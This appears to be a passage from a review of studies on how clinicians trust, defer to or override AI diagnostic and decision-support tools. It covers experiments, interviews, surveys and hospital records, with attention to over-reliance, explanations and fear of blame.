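On these figures, dermatologists were more likely to lose a right answer after wrong advice (14%) than to gain one after right advice (10%). The scoring explains part of this. A malignant lesion counted as correctly classified only if the slider was above 60, so moving from 65 to 58 was enough to lose a right answer, while someone who started at 30 had to cross the middle of the scale to gain one. Dermatologists moved the slider slightly further toward right advice than toward wrong advice.

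Dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, good and bad. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 5 percentage points more relative AI reliance and about 7 points less relative self-reliance. Küper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these measures, but the published test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The reported figures appear to be unsquared correlations. A general tendency to trust technology had the same two effects because people with that tendency trusted this AI more.

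More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less. They were less likely to follow its correct advice and more likely to keep their own correct answers. The effect through trust was small, with 20 years of experience shifting each measure by about two percentage points. In signal detection terms, experience changed the threshold for accepting advice, with no sign that it improved sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Accuracy did not rise with experience either, and dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained about as much from the AI (0.7 points) as the rest did (1.1 points).

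Dermatologists' confidence in their first answer predicted their performance better than years of practice did. Those who showed high confidence by putting the slider near one end were right more often and better at keeping correct answers, and they were not clearly worse at accepting corrections. Enjoyment of hard thinking made no clear difference, though it might matter more when there is an explanation to think about.

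### Low skill that looks like deference

In a task with two possible answers, a clinician who receives wrong advice usually ends up right only by starting with the right answer and keeping it:

right final answers = share right unaided × share of those answers kept

In this invented example, two clinicians receive wrong advice and are equally willing to give up a right answer:

| Clinician | Right unaided | Right answers kept | Right at the end | Apparent over-reliance |
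|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled at the task | 80% | 80% | 64% | 36% |
| New to the task | 40% | 80% | 32% | 68% |

A researcher who recorded only final answers would conclude that the second clinician deferred to the AI almost twice as much. This effect was large in Küper's results. After wrong advice, 625 of the dermatologists' 1,115 final answers were wrong, but 543 of those had been wrong or undecided before the advice appeared. The other 82 had been right.

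A display that asks doctors for their own opinion before showing the AI's may help those who defer too readily. Doctors who can't do the task need training or help from a colleague, and an explanation will help them only if it supplies the knowledge they lack.

Skill at a task is also different from seniority. A cardiologist with 30 years in practice may be a novice at judging moles. Even among the dermatologists, years in the specialty did not predict accuracy on these images.

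### Nurses who accepted advice they trusted less

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was right.

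Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. These figures include 50 decisions that participants failed to record, which were counted as rejections. Without those decisions, the figures are 87% and 52%. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale.

Choudhury and colleagues see a possible gap between how people feel about advice and what they do with it, but the gap may be smaller than it sounds. In their statistical model, a nurse with up to ten years' experience looking at easier cases rated right recommendations at about 4.8 and wrong ones at about 4.0, the middle of the scale. Someone undecided about a recommendation might well accept it half the time.

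The acceptance rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a threshold of about −0.5. So participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they accepted the tool's advice too readily, given that it was wrong more than half the time.

The experiment can't show why participants accepted so many errors, because nobody recorded what they would have decided alone. If they could recognise 90% of the errors unaided but acted on only 56% of those judgments, they would have accepted about half the wrong advice out of deference. They would have accepted the same share, mostly through lack of skill, if they could recognise only 55% of the errors and acted on 91% of those judgments. Lack of skill is plausible, since most participants were nurses and the researchers did not intend to test independent diagnosis.

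Participants with more than ten years' experience lowered their trust more when a recommendation was wrong than less experienced participants did. This is some evidence that experience improves discernment, but it comes from one of six exploratory comparisons in a small sample, and the study compared trust ratings rather than decisions.

### Experts who passed over right advice

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, did record unaided decisions. They showed 22 endoscopists videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heatmap. These figures come from the published counts:

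| Measure | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right without AI | 71% (201 of 282) | 68% (509 of 752) |
| Wrong answer corrected after right advice | 28% (16 of 57) | 38% (70 of 183) |
| Right answer kept against wrong advice | 72% (13 of 18) | 71% (37 of 52) |
| Right with AI | 74% (208 of 282) | 75% (562 of 752) |

Experts were no better than less expert participants at resisting wrong advice, and they followed correct advice less often. In 16% of cases, participants ended up wrong despite correct advice, nearly always by sticking with an error they had already made. The AI was right in 85% of cases, so both groups would have done better by copying its answers.

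The comparison between the groups is weak, however. The total of 1,034 readings is roughly what 22 people would produce by reading 48 videos each, but at that rate four experts would have produced only 192 readings, not 282. Even if the counts are right, 18 cases are too few to show whether experts are better at resisting wrong advice.

Expert endoscopists were more confident than non-experts with and without the AI, regardless of their performance. The AI made both groups more confident, and taking it away lowered their confidence but not their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 9, confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 when participants corrected an error and from 2.8 to 3.8 when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Only the first increase was statistically significant, which may be because there were 91 corrections and 31 harmful switches. Increased confidence after changing a diagnosis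 was therefore little evidence that the change was an improvement.

The heatmap may also have worked as an unintended confidence score. It had stayed on the screen continuously for more than three seconds in 82% of successful corrections, compared with 38% of harmful switches. A steady heatmap may have persuaded people, or it may have been more common when the AI was right. Participants whom Roser and colleagues asked why they had ignored the AI often could say only that it "did not feel right".

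### What physicians say while they decide

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) asked 68 medical students and junior doctors and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For each patient, participants had a CT scan and a table of lung measurements, which always pointed to the right diagnosis. After hearing that the AI was 90% accurate, each diagnosed one patient without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice.

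The main experiment tested 47 novices. Without advice, 77% made the right diagnosis, compared with 90% when the advice was right and 55% when it was wrong. The researchers analysed how 44 of the novices responded to wrong advice. Of these, 36 first reached the right diagnosis but only 24 ended with it, so at least 12 abandoned a correct diagnosis, which low skill alone can't explain.

In the recordings, participants handled disagreements with the AI in several ways. One recognised COPD, noticed that the AI disagreed, wondered which was more accurate and switched to its diagnosis without looking at the scan again. Another reinterpreted the signs of COPD as emphysema alone, which let him accept the AI's answer. A third rejected the AI's wrong advice because she thought one lung measurement had misled it. She reached the right diagnosis for the wrong reason, since that measurement was consistent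 with the others.

A fourth participant deliberately read the scan before looking at the AI's answer. When she saw that it differed from hers, she went through the scan again, considered what might support each diagnosis and kept her own. Jussupow and colleagues call this active consideration, which combines checking one's own reasoning (self-monitoring) with checking the AI's (system-monitoring). They conclude that only this approach works both when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong.

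People who explained away the AI's answer were about as confident on average (3.34) as those who considered both sides (3.30). Those who simply sided with the AI against their own view were the least confident (1.81).

The radiologists ignored advice that contradicted them more often than novices did, even when it was right. When the advice was wrong, they checked more carefully than novices but more often found an interpretation that fit it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices', but with only 12 radiologists, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Experience may not be the only reason the radiologists ignored advice more often, because eight of them saw it only after forming an opinion, and novices also ignored it more often when they saw it in that order.

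None of these physicians saw explanations. A list of reasons could help someone weighing both diagnoses, but it would also give the second participant more material for talking himself into the AI's answer.

### What eye movements can show

Thinking aloud may make people more deliberate than usual. Eye tracking interferes less, but its results are harder to interpret. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they distinguished melanomas from ordinary moles in 16 images. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation that named the visual features behind the diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

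Dermatologists made more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, whether or not it explained its diagnosis. With the diagnosis alone, they averaged 19.6 fixations when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7.

The extra looking could mean that a dermatologist was checking the lesion, trying to find a flaw in the explanation or failing to understand it. The image may also have been difficult, since difficult images produce both disagreement and longer searches. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking cannot show why someone looked at something. Part of the increase with explanations may have occurred because there was more on the screen.

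The study's definition of disagreement also hides the dermatologists who matter most for over-reliance. It compared the AI's diagnosis with the one the dermatologist gave after seeing the AI's, so a dermatologist who doubted a wrong AI diagnosis, looked hard at the image and was then persuaded would count as agreeing.

More experienced dermatologists made fewer eye fixations, with a correlation of −0.44 when the AI gave only a diagnosis and −0.31 when it also gave explanations. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as efficient searching, but it could also mean less checking, and gaze data alone can't distinguish the two.

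Dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain. Thirty-four dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same, and experience did not predict who improved. Because everyone worked without explanations first, practice may have contributed. With explanations, dermatologists disagreed with the AI in 95 of 753 readings, down from 109. If the AI was right wherever agreement increased, the added agreement would account for almost two points of the 2.8-point gain.

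### Beliefs that survive contrary results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, reports two experiments testing whether doctors who accept a wrong recommendation learn from what happens to their patients. Participants were online recruits who said they were doctors, with more than ten years' experience on average. They saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

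| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recovery with drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without drug | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 out of 100 | 47 out of 100 |
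| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, many patients labelled as less sensitive did not get a drug that would have helped them. In the second, physicians believed that a useless drug worked, and worked better in the group the AI had picked out.

Part of the reason may be that the label affected which evidence physicians saw. At the average rates in the second experiment, a physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the others. About 16 of those 23 recovered, as did about eight of the 11, so a physician who recalled recoveries after treatment would remember twice as many in the first group. Discovering that the drug did nothing required comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients went untreated. Physicians who treated more patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective.

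The experiments had no group without labels, so the AI may not have caused the general belief that the useless drug worked. People often see a benefit when most patients recover anyway. But the difference that participants wrongly saw between the two groups of patients can only have come from the labels.

The researchers consider another interpretation: the physicians reasonably deferred to a classification system because they knew nothing about the disease. They had no reason to think the system was experimental, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established protocols. This could justify their early treatment decisions, but it is a weaker defence of their final ratings because they had seen 60 outcomes by then. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how they used the drug.

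Seniority did little to prevent people from being misled, because the disease was invented and nobody could have expertise in it. Feedback wasn't enough either, because it showed what happened after each decision but not what would have happened after the alternative. A performance record comparing treated and untreated patients under each label would supply that information, though the researchers did not test one.

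### Weighing the two claims

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, including Küper's. Its counts give only partial support to the idea that experience protects:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Who gained more accuracy from AI? | Non-experts in 6 studies, experts in 2, no clear difference in 9 |
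| Did experts follow advice less often? | Yes in 5 studies, no clear relationship in 5 |
| Did experts follow wrong advice less often? | Yes in 2 studies |

Such counts give a small study as much weight as a large one, and a study that finds no clear difference may have had too few participants to detect one. The studies also defined experts differently, some by years of practice and others by specialist training, which may explain some of the disagreement.

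The reviewers think expertise mainly predicts how readily clinicians accept advice. Reluctance to accept advice limited the accuracy of the dermatologists in Küper's study, who were right only 65% of the time even with help from an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

Novices sometimes gain more from AI than experts do, even when they are no better at judging its advice, because they make more errors that the tool can correct. In the Barrett's study, non-experts improved by 7 percentage points and experts by 2.5, although both groups abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice at about the same rate.

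Less evidence supports the claim that explanations help novices most. Marks on chest X-rays clearly helped physicians who were not radiologists, but all the advice in that experiment was correct. The benefit in the eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, was unrelated to experience. The review also describes one experiment in which explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts, and another in which experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

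These results may conflict because some explanations require more knowledge than others. A junior doctor may need only a box around a rib fracture, but won't learn from a red patch how fluid from a failing heart looks on an X-ray.

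## Interviews and surveys: emotion, responsibility and what clinicians ask for

Most experiments record what clinicians decide, but not how they feel about disagreeing with a machine or whether they worry about being blamed. Researchers usually study those questions through interviews and surveys, which suggest why a doctor might accept a recommendation they doubt and show what clinicians would like developers to put on the screen.

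### Trust as a judgement and trust as a feeling

Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, distinguishes cognition-based trust, which depends on how clear and technically capable a tool seems, from affect-based trust, which comes from emotional bonds and past experience with AI. A doctor who once missed a case of heart failure after following the X-ray tool might accept that it is accurate on average and still feel uneasy every time it suggests pneumonia.

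An explanation mainly informs a doctor's judgement, so it may do little to reduce that kind of unease. A doctor who already likes the tool may not read the explanation.

Rosenbacke's review screened 778 articles found by March 2023 and kept ten that tested how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations increased trust in five studies and could either raise or lower it in two. The other three found no effect or reached no conclusion. All ten treated trust as a judgement. Only two also considered feelings, and neither measured them directly. In one of these, physicians and pharmacists thought aloud while considering cancer prescriptions, and the researchers suggested that feelings might override deliberate thought when people skipped or misapplied explanations. In later interview studies, researchers have asked participants about their feelings, but usually after the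 event or about an imagined tool.

Even the evidence on judgement is weaker than it looks from the count alone. One of the five increases comes from a survey in which 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had raised their trust. In another, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI if they found its results explainable, but this association doesn't show that adding explanations raised trust. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. None of the ten studies assessed how much trust would have been appropriate.

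### Relief when the tool agrees

In several interview studies, clinicians felt reassured when the tool agreed with them. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues asked five psychologists at a Danish online clinic to try a tool that suggests which of four conditions to treat. The psychologists assessed invented patients, then saw the AI's prediction, its uncertainty and the factors for and against it. Their trust grew as the AI's answers matched their own. One said "I trust it more because I agree with it", but added that the AI and the psychologist might both be wrong.

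Agreement was weak evidence here that the tool was right, because the psychologists and the AI used the same questionnaires and the AI had been trained on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists. The AI could simply have been reproducing the clinic's habits, including any bad ones. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. Once the psychologists trusted the tool, a disagreement made them stop and compare its reasoning with their own, but they continued to trust it.

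One explanation did help several psychologists notice an answer they had overlooked. The patient, who feared bridges and heights, was hard to assess because his total questionnaire scores were low. The AI suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to his answer that he had a phobia, which the psychologists could check in seconds. Because the suggestion was right, this example doesn't show whether a similar explanation would help them recognize a wrong one.

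Radiologists described the same reassurance in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The researchers interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, each with about four years' experience of AI for chest X-rays, and 10 AI experts. Several radiologists said they make a preliminary diagnosis from the X-ray, consult the AI, and then return to the X-ray to compare. One compared the AI to a friend who helps her. She said that if it flags the area she is already worried about, "then we're done", but if it flags somewhere else, she investigates.

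This routine can catch abnormalities that the radiologist missed, but radiologists stop looking once they and the AI agree, even when both are wrong. If the doctor treating the man with heart failure already suspected pneumonia, a red patch over the lower right lung would reassure them when they should have questioned that diagnosis.

HIV clinicians said they would use explanations in a similar way. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that rates the risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls HIV. Participants wanted more explanation when the rating differed from their own view. One said they "might click on it" in such a case, but doubted they would if the rating matched their instinct.

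That remark describes what the participant expected to do. Wu and colleagues did not report how often people opened explanations, and the mock-up displayed preset risk levels. If clinicians do behave this way, an explanation can affect only the cases where they disagree with the tool. It might lead them to accept a correction or to abandon a right answer. It can't help them notice an error they share with the tool, because they won't read the explanation when they agree.

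### Self-doubt and the fear of contradicting a machine

When an AI tool disagrees with a clinician, the clinician may doubt the tool or their own judgment. One Thai radiologist said some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because "they're afraid to argue with it". She added that senior doctors who are very confident in themselves may see no need for AI.

She was describing colleagues, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. Her account does fit Jussupow and colleagues' recordings, in which people who sided with the AI against their own view were the least confident. An explanation might help such a doctor by giving them something specific to dispute, but it might also make the AI seem harder to contradict.

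Most participants in the Thai study thought doctors more often trusted AI too little than too much. One AI expert blamed this more on extra steps than on suspicion, and said doctors would not use a system that added steps. Low use can therefore reflect irritation as much as distrust.

### Mixed feelings and loss of control

Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, treated emotional reactions as a separate category. They interviewed 20 health professionals in the English West Midlands, including 13 qualified or trainee general practitioners (GPs). Most participants had little or no experience of AI in healthcare. The researchers described a tool that would suggest treatments for people with several long-term conditions, and based the discussion on an invented patient who needed an antidepressant. For nurses and pharmacists, the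 decision was about diabetes or blood pressure drugs instead.

| Reaction that the researchers classed as emotional | Participants out of 20 |
|---|---:|
| Concern about the relationship with patients | 20 |
| Excitement or other positive responses | 17 |
| Concern that AI could be dangerous or inaccurate | 14 |
| AI as strange or unnerving | 13 |
| AI as inevitable | 11 |
| Concern about misuse of data | 7 |

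At least ten people must have expressed both excitement and some sense that AI was unnerving, because those two rows add up to 30. But people who mentioned frightening possibilities were typically describing fears they expected others to have. Even this study doesn't fully separate feeling from judgement, because some of its categories are as much beliefs as emotions. For example, someone can calmly conclude that a tool is inaccurate.

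Participants used some of their strongest language about losing control. One GP never wanted to become "a servant of an AI", and 16 participants wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee any decision. Yet 11 said the tool might relieve some of the burden of deciding and reinforce their choice when they were unsure. A GP may hold both views, insisting on the final say but welcoming support at the end of a ten-minute appointment with a patient who takes many drugs.

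Participants also disagreed about whether to double-check the tool. One GP would not, because doing so would remove much of its value. A trainee would check everything, because relying on the tool could lead to "lazy clinical practice". The first GP's reasoning resembles the account of over-reliance in which people stop checking when it takes too much effort for what they gain.

Clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine were less willing to trust AI for sicker patients. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 such clinicians at one US health system in early 2025. Three-quarters would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one.

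In interviews, the researchers described a man with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, to five of these clinicians. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine early steps, such as giving the first fluids, but more open to it for complicated choices, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure. This seems to conflict with the survey. Clinicians may most want help with hard decisions and also most fear errors in them, but five interviews are too few to establish this.

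### Blame, safety and who will help

Three of the 20 participants in Cooper and colleagues' study raised the concern that clinicians who reject the tool's advice might have to defend that choice if the patient does badly. Two others thought a record of the tool's reasoning could protect clinicians by justifying their decisions. This suggests another way explanations could encourage over-reliance, because a doctor who follows explained advice already has a justification on file but would have to write one to override it.

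In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) examined fear of blame by surveying 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals. All the nurses had used the same AI tool at work for at least three months. The tool recommends one of four urgency levels, and the nurse makes the final decision. Psychological safety in this study means a nurse's sense that they can use, question or override the AI, or report concerns about it, without being blamed.

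The researchers estimated how closely three perceptions were associated with a favourable attitude to the tool:

| Nurse's perception | Association with attitude | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| The tool suits triage work | 0.483 | 0.387 to 0.574 |
| It is safe to use or question the tool | 0.401 | 0.294 to 0.512 |
| The tool gives understandable reasons | 0.385 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

An association of 0.401 means that if two nurses rated the tool's fit and explanations equally but one scored a standard deviation higher on psychological safety, that nurse's attitude would be about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable. Feeling safe was about as closely linked to attitude as finding the tool explainable.

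How clear nurses found the reasons was also almost unrelated to how safe they felt questioning the tool, with an estimated correlation of about 0.05. A hospital worried about fear of blame probably can't solve the problem with a better explanation.

Because each nurse answered all the questions at one time, the survey can't show that feeling safe caused a better attitude. The evidence on perceived risk, which covered worries about errors, the law and accountability, was weaker still. A favourable attitude seemed less likely to lead nurses to intend to use the tool if they perceived more risk, but the confidence interval for that difference (−0.255 to 0.021) includes zero.

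Jiang and colleagues didn't measure discernment either. Attitude and intention scores can't show whether a nurse who feels safe would overrule more bad recommendations or would use the tool more and accept whatever it suggests.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The original study, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked what information clinicians needed and, according to Mingels and colleagues, assumed that more and better information would lead to safe use.

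Their second analysis found that participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. A heatmap may show a doctor where the tool found signs of pneumonia, but not whom to contact if the tool is repeatedly wrong, or whether the hospital will support a doctor who overruled it.

The original interviewer did not ask specifically about these themes, and only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part. Eight of those who declined said they had no time, so the sample may underrepresent clinicians who would find extra checking hardest.

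Thai radiologists suggested a partial remedy: a quick way to mark the AI's errors while reading images, especially repeated false alarms from nipple shadows or heart-monitor leads. Clinicians who disagreed with the AI could then report the disagreement instead of just giving in or ignoring the tool. This would help only if someone read the reports and acted on them.

### What clinicians mean by transparency

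Clinicians almost always say they want transparency. In Darla and colleagues' survey, all 57 respondents rated it important or very important. Seventy-nine per cent agreed that understanding the AI's outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency.

The gap is poor evidence for that conclusion, because one statement is about whether understanding raises trust in general and the other is about whether AI is reliable. A clinician could agree with both or with only one, whatever effect a real explanation would have on them. Many respondents were also giving an opinion about tools they had never worked with, since only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice. Seventy-nine per cent agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks, which suggests that they wanted more than a reason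 to trust it.

People may also value transparency before they clearly understand what it involves. Bjelogrlic and colleagues studied a panel of 31 people at a European university hospital, made up of 11 health professionals plus patients and other staff. Of the 29 members they questioned, 13 had never encountered the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do left their requests largely unchanged, and their ratings moved by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The researchers conclude that the demand for transparency came more from the clinical stakes and a wish for human oversight than from technical knowledge.

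In the chest X-ray interviews, radiologists wanted to know where the tool had found something, how likely it rated an abnormality to be, and which findings it tended to get wrong. They did not expect to understand the algorithm. Many also wanted to keep the AI's marks hidden until they had formed their own impression. This would give them the benefits of deciding first without the software forcing them to.

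AI experts wanted to add short written reports like a radiologist's and information about the training data. Some radiologists also wanted written reasons, but others warned against crowding the screen. One AI expert pointed out that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place.

### Requests that current explanations can't meet

Some clinicians ask for causes and consequences, but common explanation methods describe what influenced a prediction. One GP in Cooper and colleagues' study wanted the tool to explain its choice of antidepressant for Janet by comparing the risks of the options. Taking sertraline with aspirin could increase her risk of bleeding, but an alternative might cause weight gain or raise her blood pressure. The psychiatrist treating the woman with hypertensive heart disease needed the same kind of comparison.

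An HIV clinician wanted to see how much drug use, missed treatment and homelessness each contributed to a patient's risk. If homelessness accounted for 15 percentage points of a 67% risk, the clinician would ask a social worker to look for housing. Another clinician said that if half the risk came from lack of transport, they would deal with that first.

These plans are sensible, but they rely on reading the explanation as a list of causes. Wu and colleagues' mock-up used LIME, which doesn't estimate how much finding the patient a home would lower their risk. Housing would be worth arranging anyway, so this misreading might do little harm there, but it could be dangerous if it led a clinician to stop a drug.

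Several participants wanted the tool to do more than estimate risk. They could already recognise a patient in trouble from the viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, and one said "I need something to intervene on". Recommending an action could be more useful than giving a risk score, but it would also create more chances for the tool to be wrong about something important.

Clinicians' preferences can conflict with their stated principles. Darla and colleagues showed 11 people pairs of mock alerts suggesting a different intravenous fluid. Ten preferred alerts they could choose to open, and seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the supporting study. Eight preferred the alert that did not mention AI, even though all of them stressed the importance of explainability. Some were tired of the term "AI", and one thought seeing it on every alert could cause mistrust.

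Removing the label might make an alert more acceptable, but it would also remove a reminder to watch for automated errors. The evidence for this preference is tentative because the alerts in each pair differed in several ways, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. Several of the researchers were also involved in a trial of the system they had based the alerts on.

### Trust without evidence of accuracy

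When researchers ask what makes an AI tool trustworthy, clinicians often mention evidence that it works. In *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez), which drew on six interviews and 41 questionnaires, health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, though they still wanted explanations. The Danish psychologists also liked seeing the model's reasoning but wanted proof of its validity before relying on it in practice. Even then, they would let it send clear cases to an interview but not turn patients away.

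Yet the psychologists' trust in the AI had already grown during the session because its answers and reasoning seemed to match their own, although nobody had shown them how often it was right. Clinicians may want evidence of accuracy and still start to trust a tool without it.

A developer could increase clinicians' trust in a tool by presenting its reasons in familiar clinical terms, without correcting any of its errors. If the tool's accuracy then fell, perhaps because the hospital's patients had changed, clinicians might trust it almost as much as before.

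In 2022, the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England proposed "appropriate confidence" as a better goal. Clinicians should adjust their confidence to the particular prediction and patient, so higher confidence isn't always an improvement. The framework also covers regulation, validation, liability and how a hospital introduces the tool, which a GP can't investigate from an on-screen recommendation in a ten-minute appointment.

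A second report later that year dealt with education and training, which still seemed to be lacking in later studies. In Cooper and colleagues' interviews, 15 of the 20 UK participants were unsure what AI was or how it differed from existing software. In the US survey, 12 of the 22 clinicians who had used AI named insufficient training as a barrier. One of the UK participants, who assesses digital products for the NHS, welcomed a mandatory checklist of minimum requirements for companies. But Cooper and colleagues describe policies for using AI safely and legally in practice as still at an early stage.

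### Why preferences are a poor test of discernment

Interviews and surveys record what clinicians believe would help them but don't measure whether it improves their discernment. One study in Rosenbacke's review examined both preferences and reliance among 41 medical practitioners considering chemotherapy prescriptions. They found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

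In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, intensive-care doctors' ratings of the explanations similarly did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Developers can still learn from interviews that a display is confusing, slow or missing something a clinician needs.

Many interviewees are also judging a tool they have never used with patients. For *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of qualitative studies, the reviewers planned to include only tools that hospitals had put into use, but they found so few eligible articles that they added studies of simulated use. Surveys of staff who work with one installed tool come closer to ordinary practice, but they still depend on what people remember and are willing to report.

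## Observation of tools in clinical use

Hospital records show what clinicians did when their decisions affected real patients, including on night shifts and years after a tool was introduced. They don't depend on what clinicians remember or are willing to admit. But they rarely show whether the clinician or the tool was right, so researchers can rarely use them to measure discernment.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used records to follow 389 radiologists at a large US academic health system. The radiologists read 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool that flags clots.

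When the tool flags a scan, the radiologist sees an orange alert and a key image with a heatmap over the suspicious region. When it finds no clot, the radiologist sees only a grey indicator. The study did not compare flags with and without heatmaps, so it can't show what the heatmap added.

### Overriding the tool

Software extracted the radiologists' diagnoses from their written reports. The researchers compared these with the tool's results for 53,880 scans:

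| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool found a clot | 8.92% | 1.74% |
| Tool found no clot | 1.57% | 87.77% |

Radiologists overrode about 16% of the tool's flags and about 2% of its negative results, which were similar numbers of scans (roughly 940 and 850). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the rates differ mainly because the tool gave about eight times as many negative results as flags.

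Some of the disagreements may not be real. If the software misread one written report in 100, about 500 of the roughly 1,800 disagreements would be false.

Override rates varied widely between radiologists. In the fifth year, the median radiologist overrode no flags, while those at the 95th percentile overrode about half. Part of this spread is probably chance, because many radiologists saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and so would see about seven flags a year. If every radiologist saw seven flags and had the same underlying override rate of 13%, more than a third would override none, and about one in 20 would override at least three.

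Female radiologists overrode 11.6% of flags on average and male radiologists 18.0% (p = 0.037), though this was one of several comparisons. Override rates did not clearly differ by experience or by shift (18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, p = 0.12).

### Learning or deference

Radiologists overrode about 30% of flags in the first year but 12% to 13% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have stopped checking it properly.

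We can't tell from the fall in overrides alone whether radiologists have become too deferential, because the records don't show how many of the overridden flags were wrong. If radiologists are now too deferential, some patients without a clot may receive blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

Staff turnover may explain part of the fall, because the average radiologist was active for only 1.7 years of the AI period. Some sites also joined later, and the vendor improved the interface. The share of scans in which radiologists diagnosed a clot rose only slightly, from 10.11% before the tool was introduced to 10.25% afterwards. This gives no sign of a surge in false diagnoses, although extra missed clots could have offset extra false diagnoses.

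### What follow-up scans suggest

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. These were the second results for patients whose first scan had produced a disagreement:

| First scan | Neither found a clot | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found a clot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the tool found a clot | 65.4% | 30.8% | 3.8% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% |

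If the percentages are taken at face value, the radiologists were right about two-thirds of the flags they rejected but wrong about just over half of the clots that only they diagnosed. However, the percentages correspond to only about 26 patients in the first row and 48 in the second.

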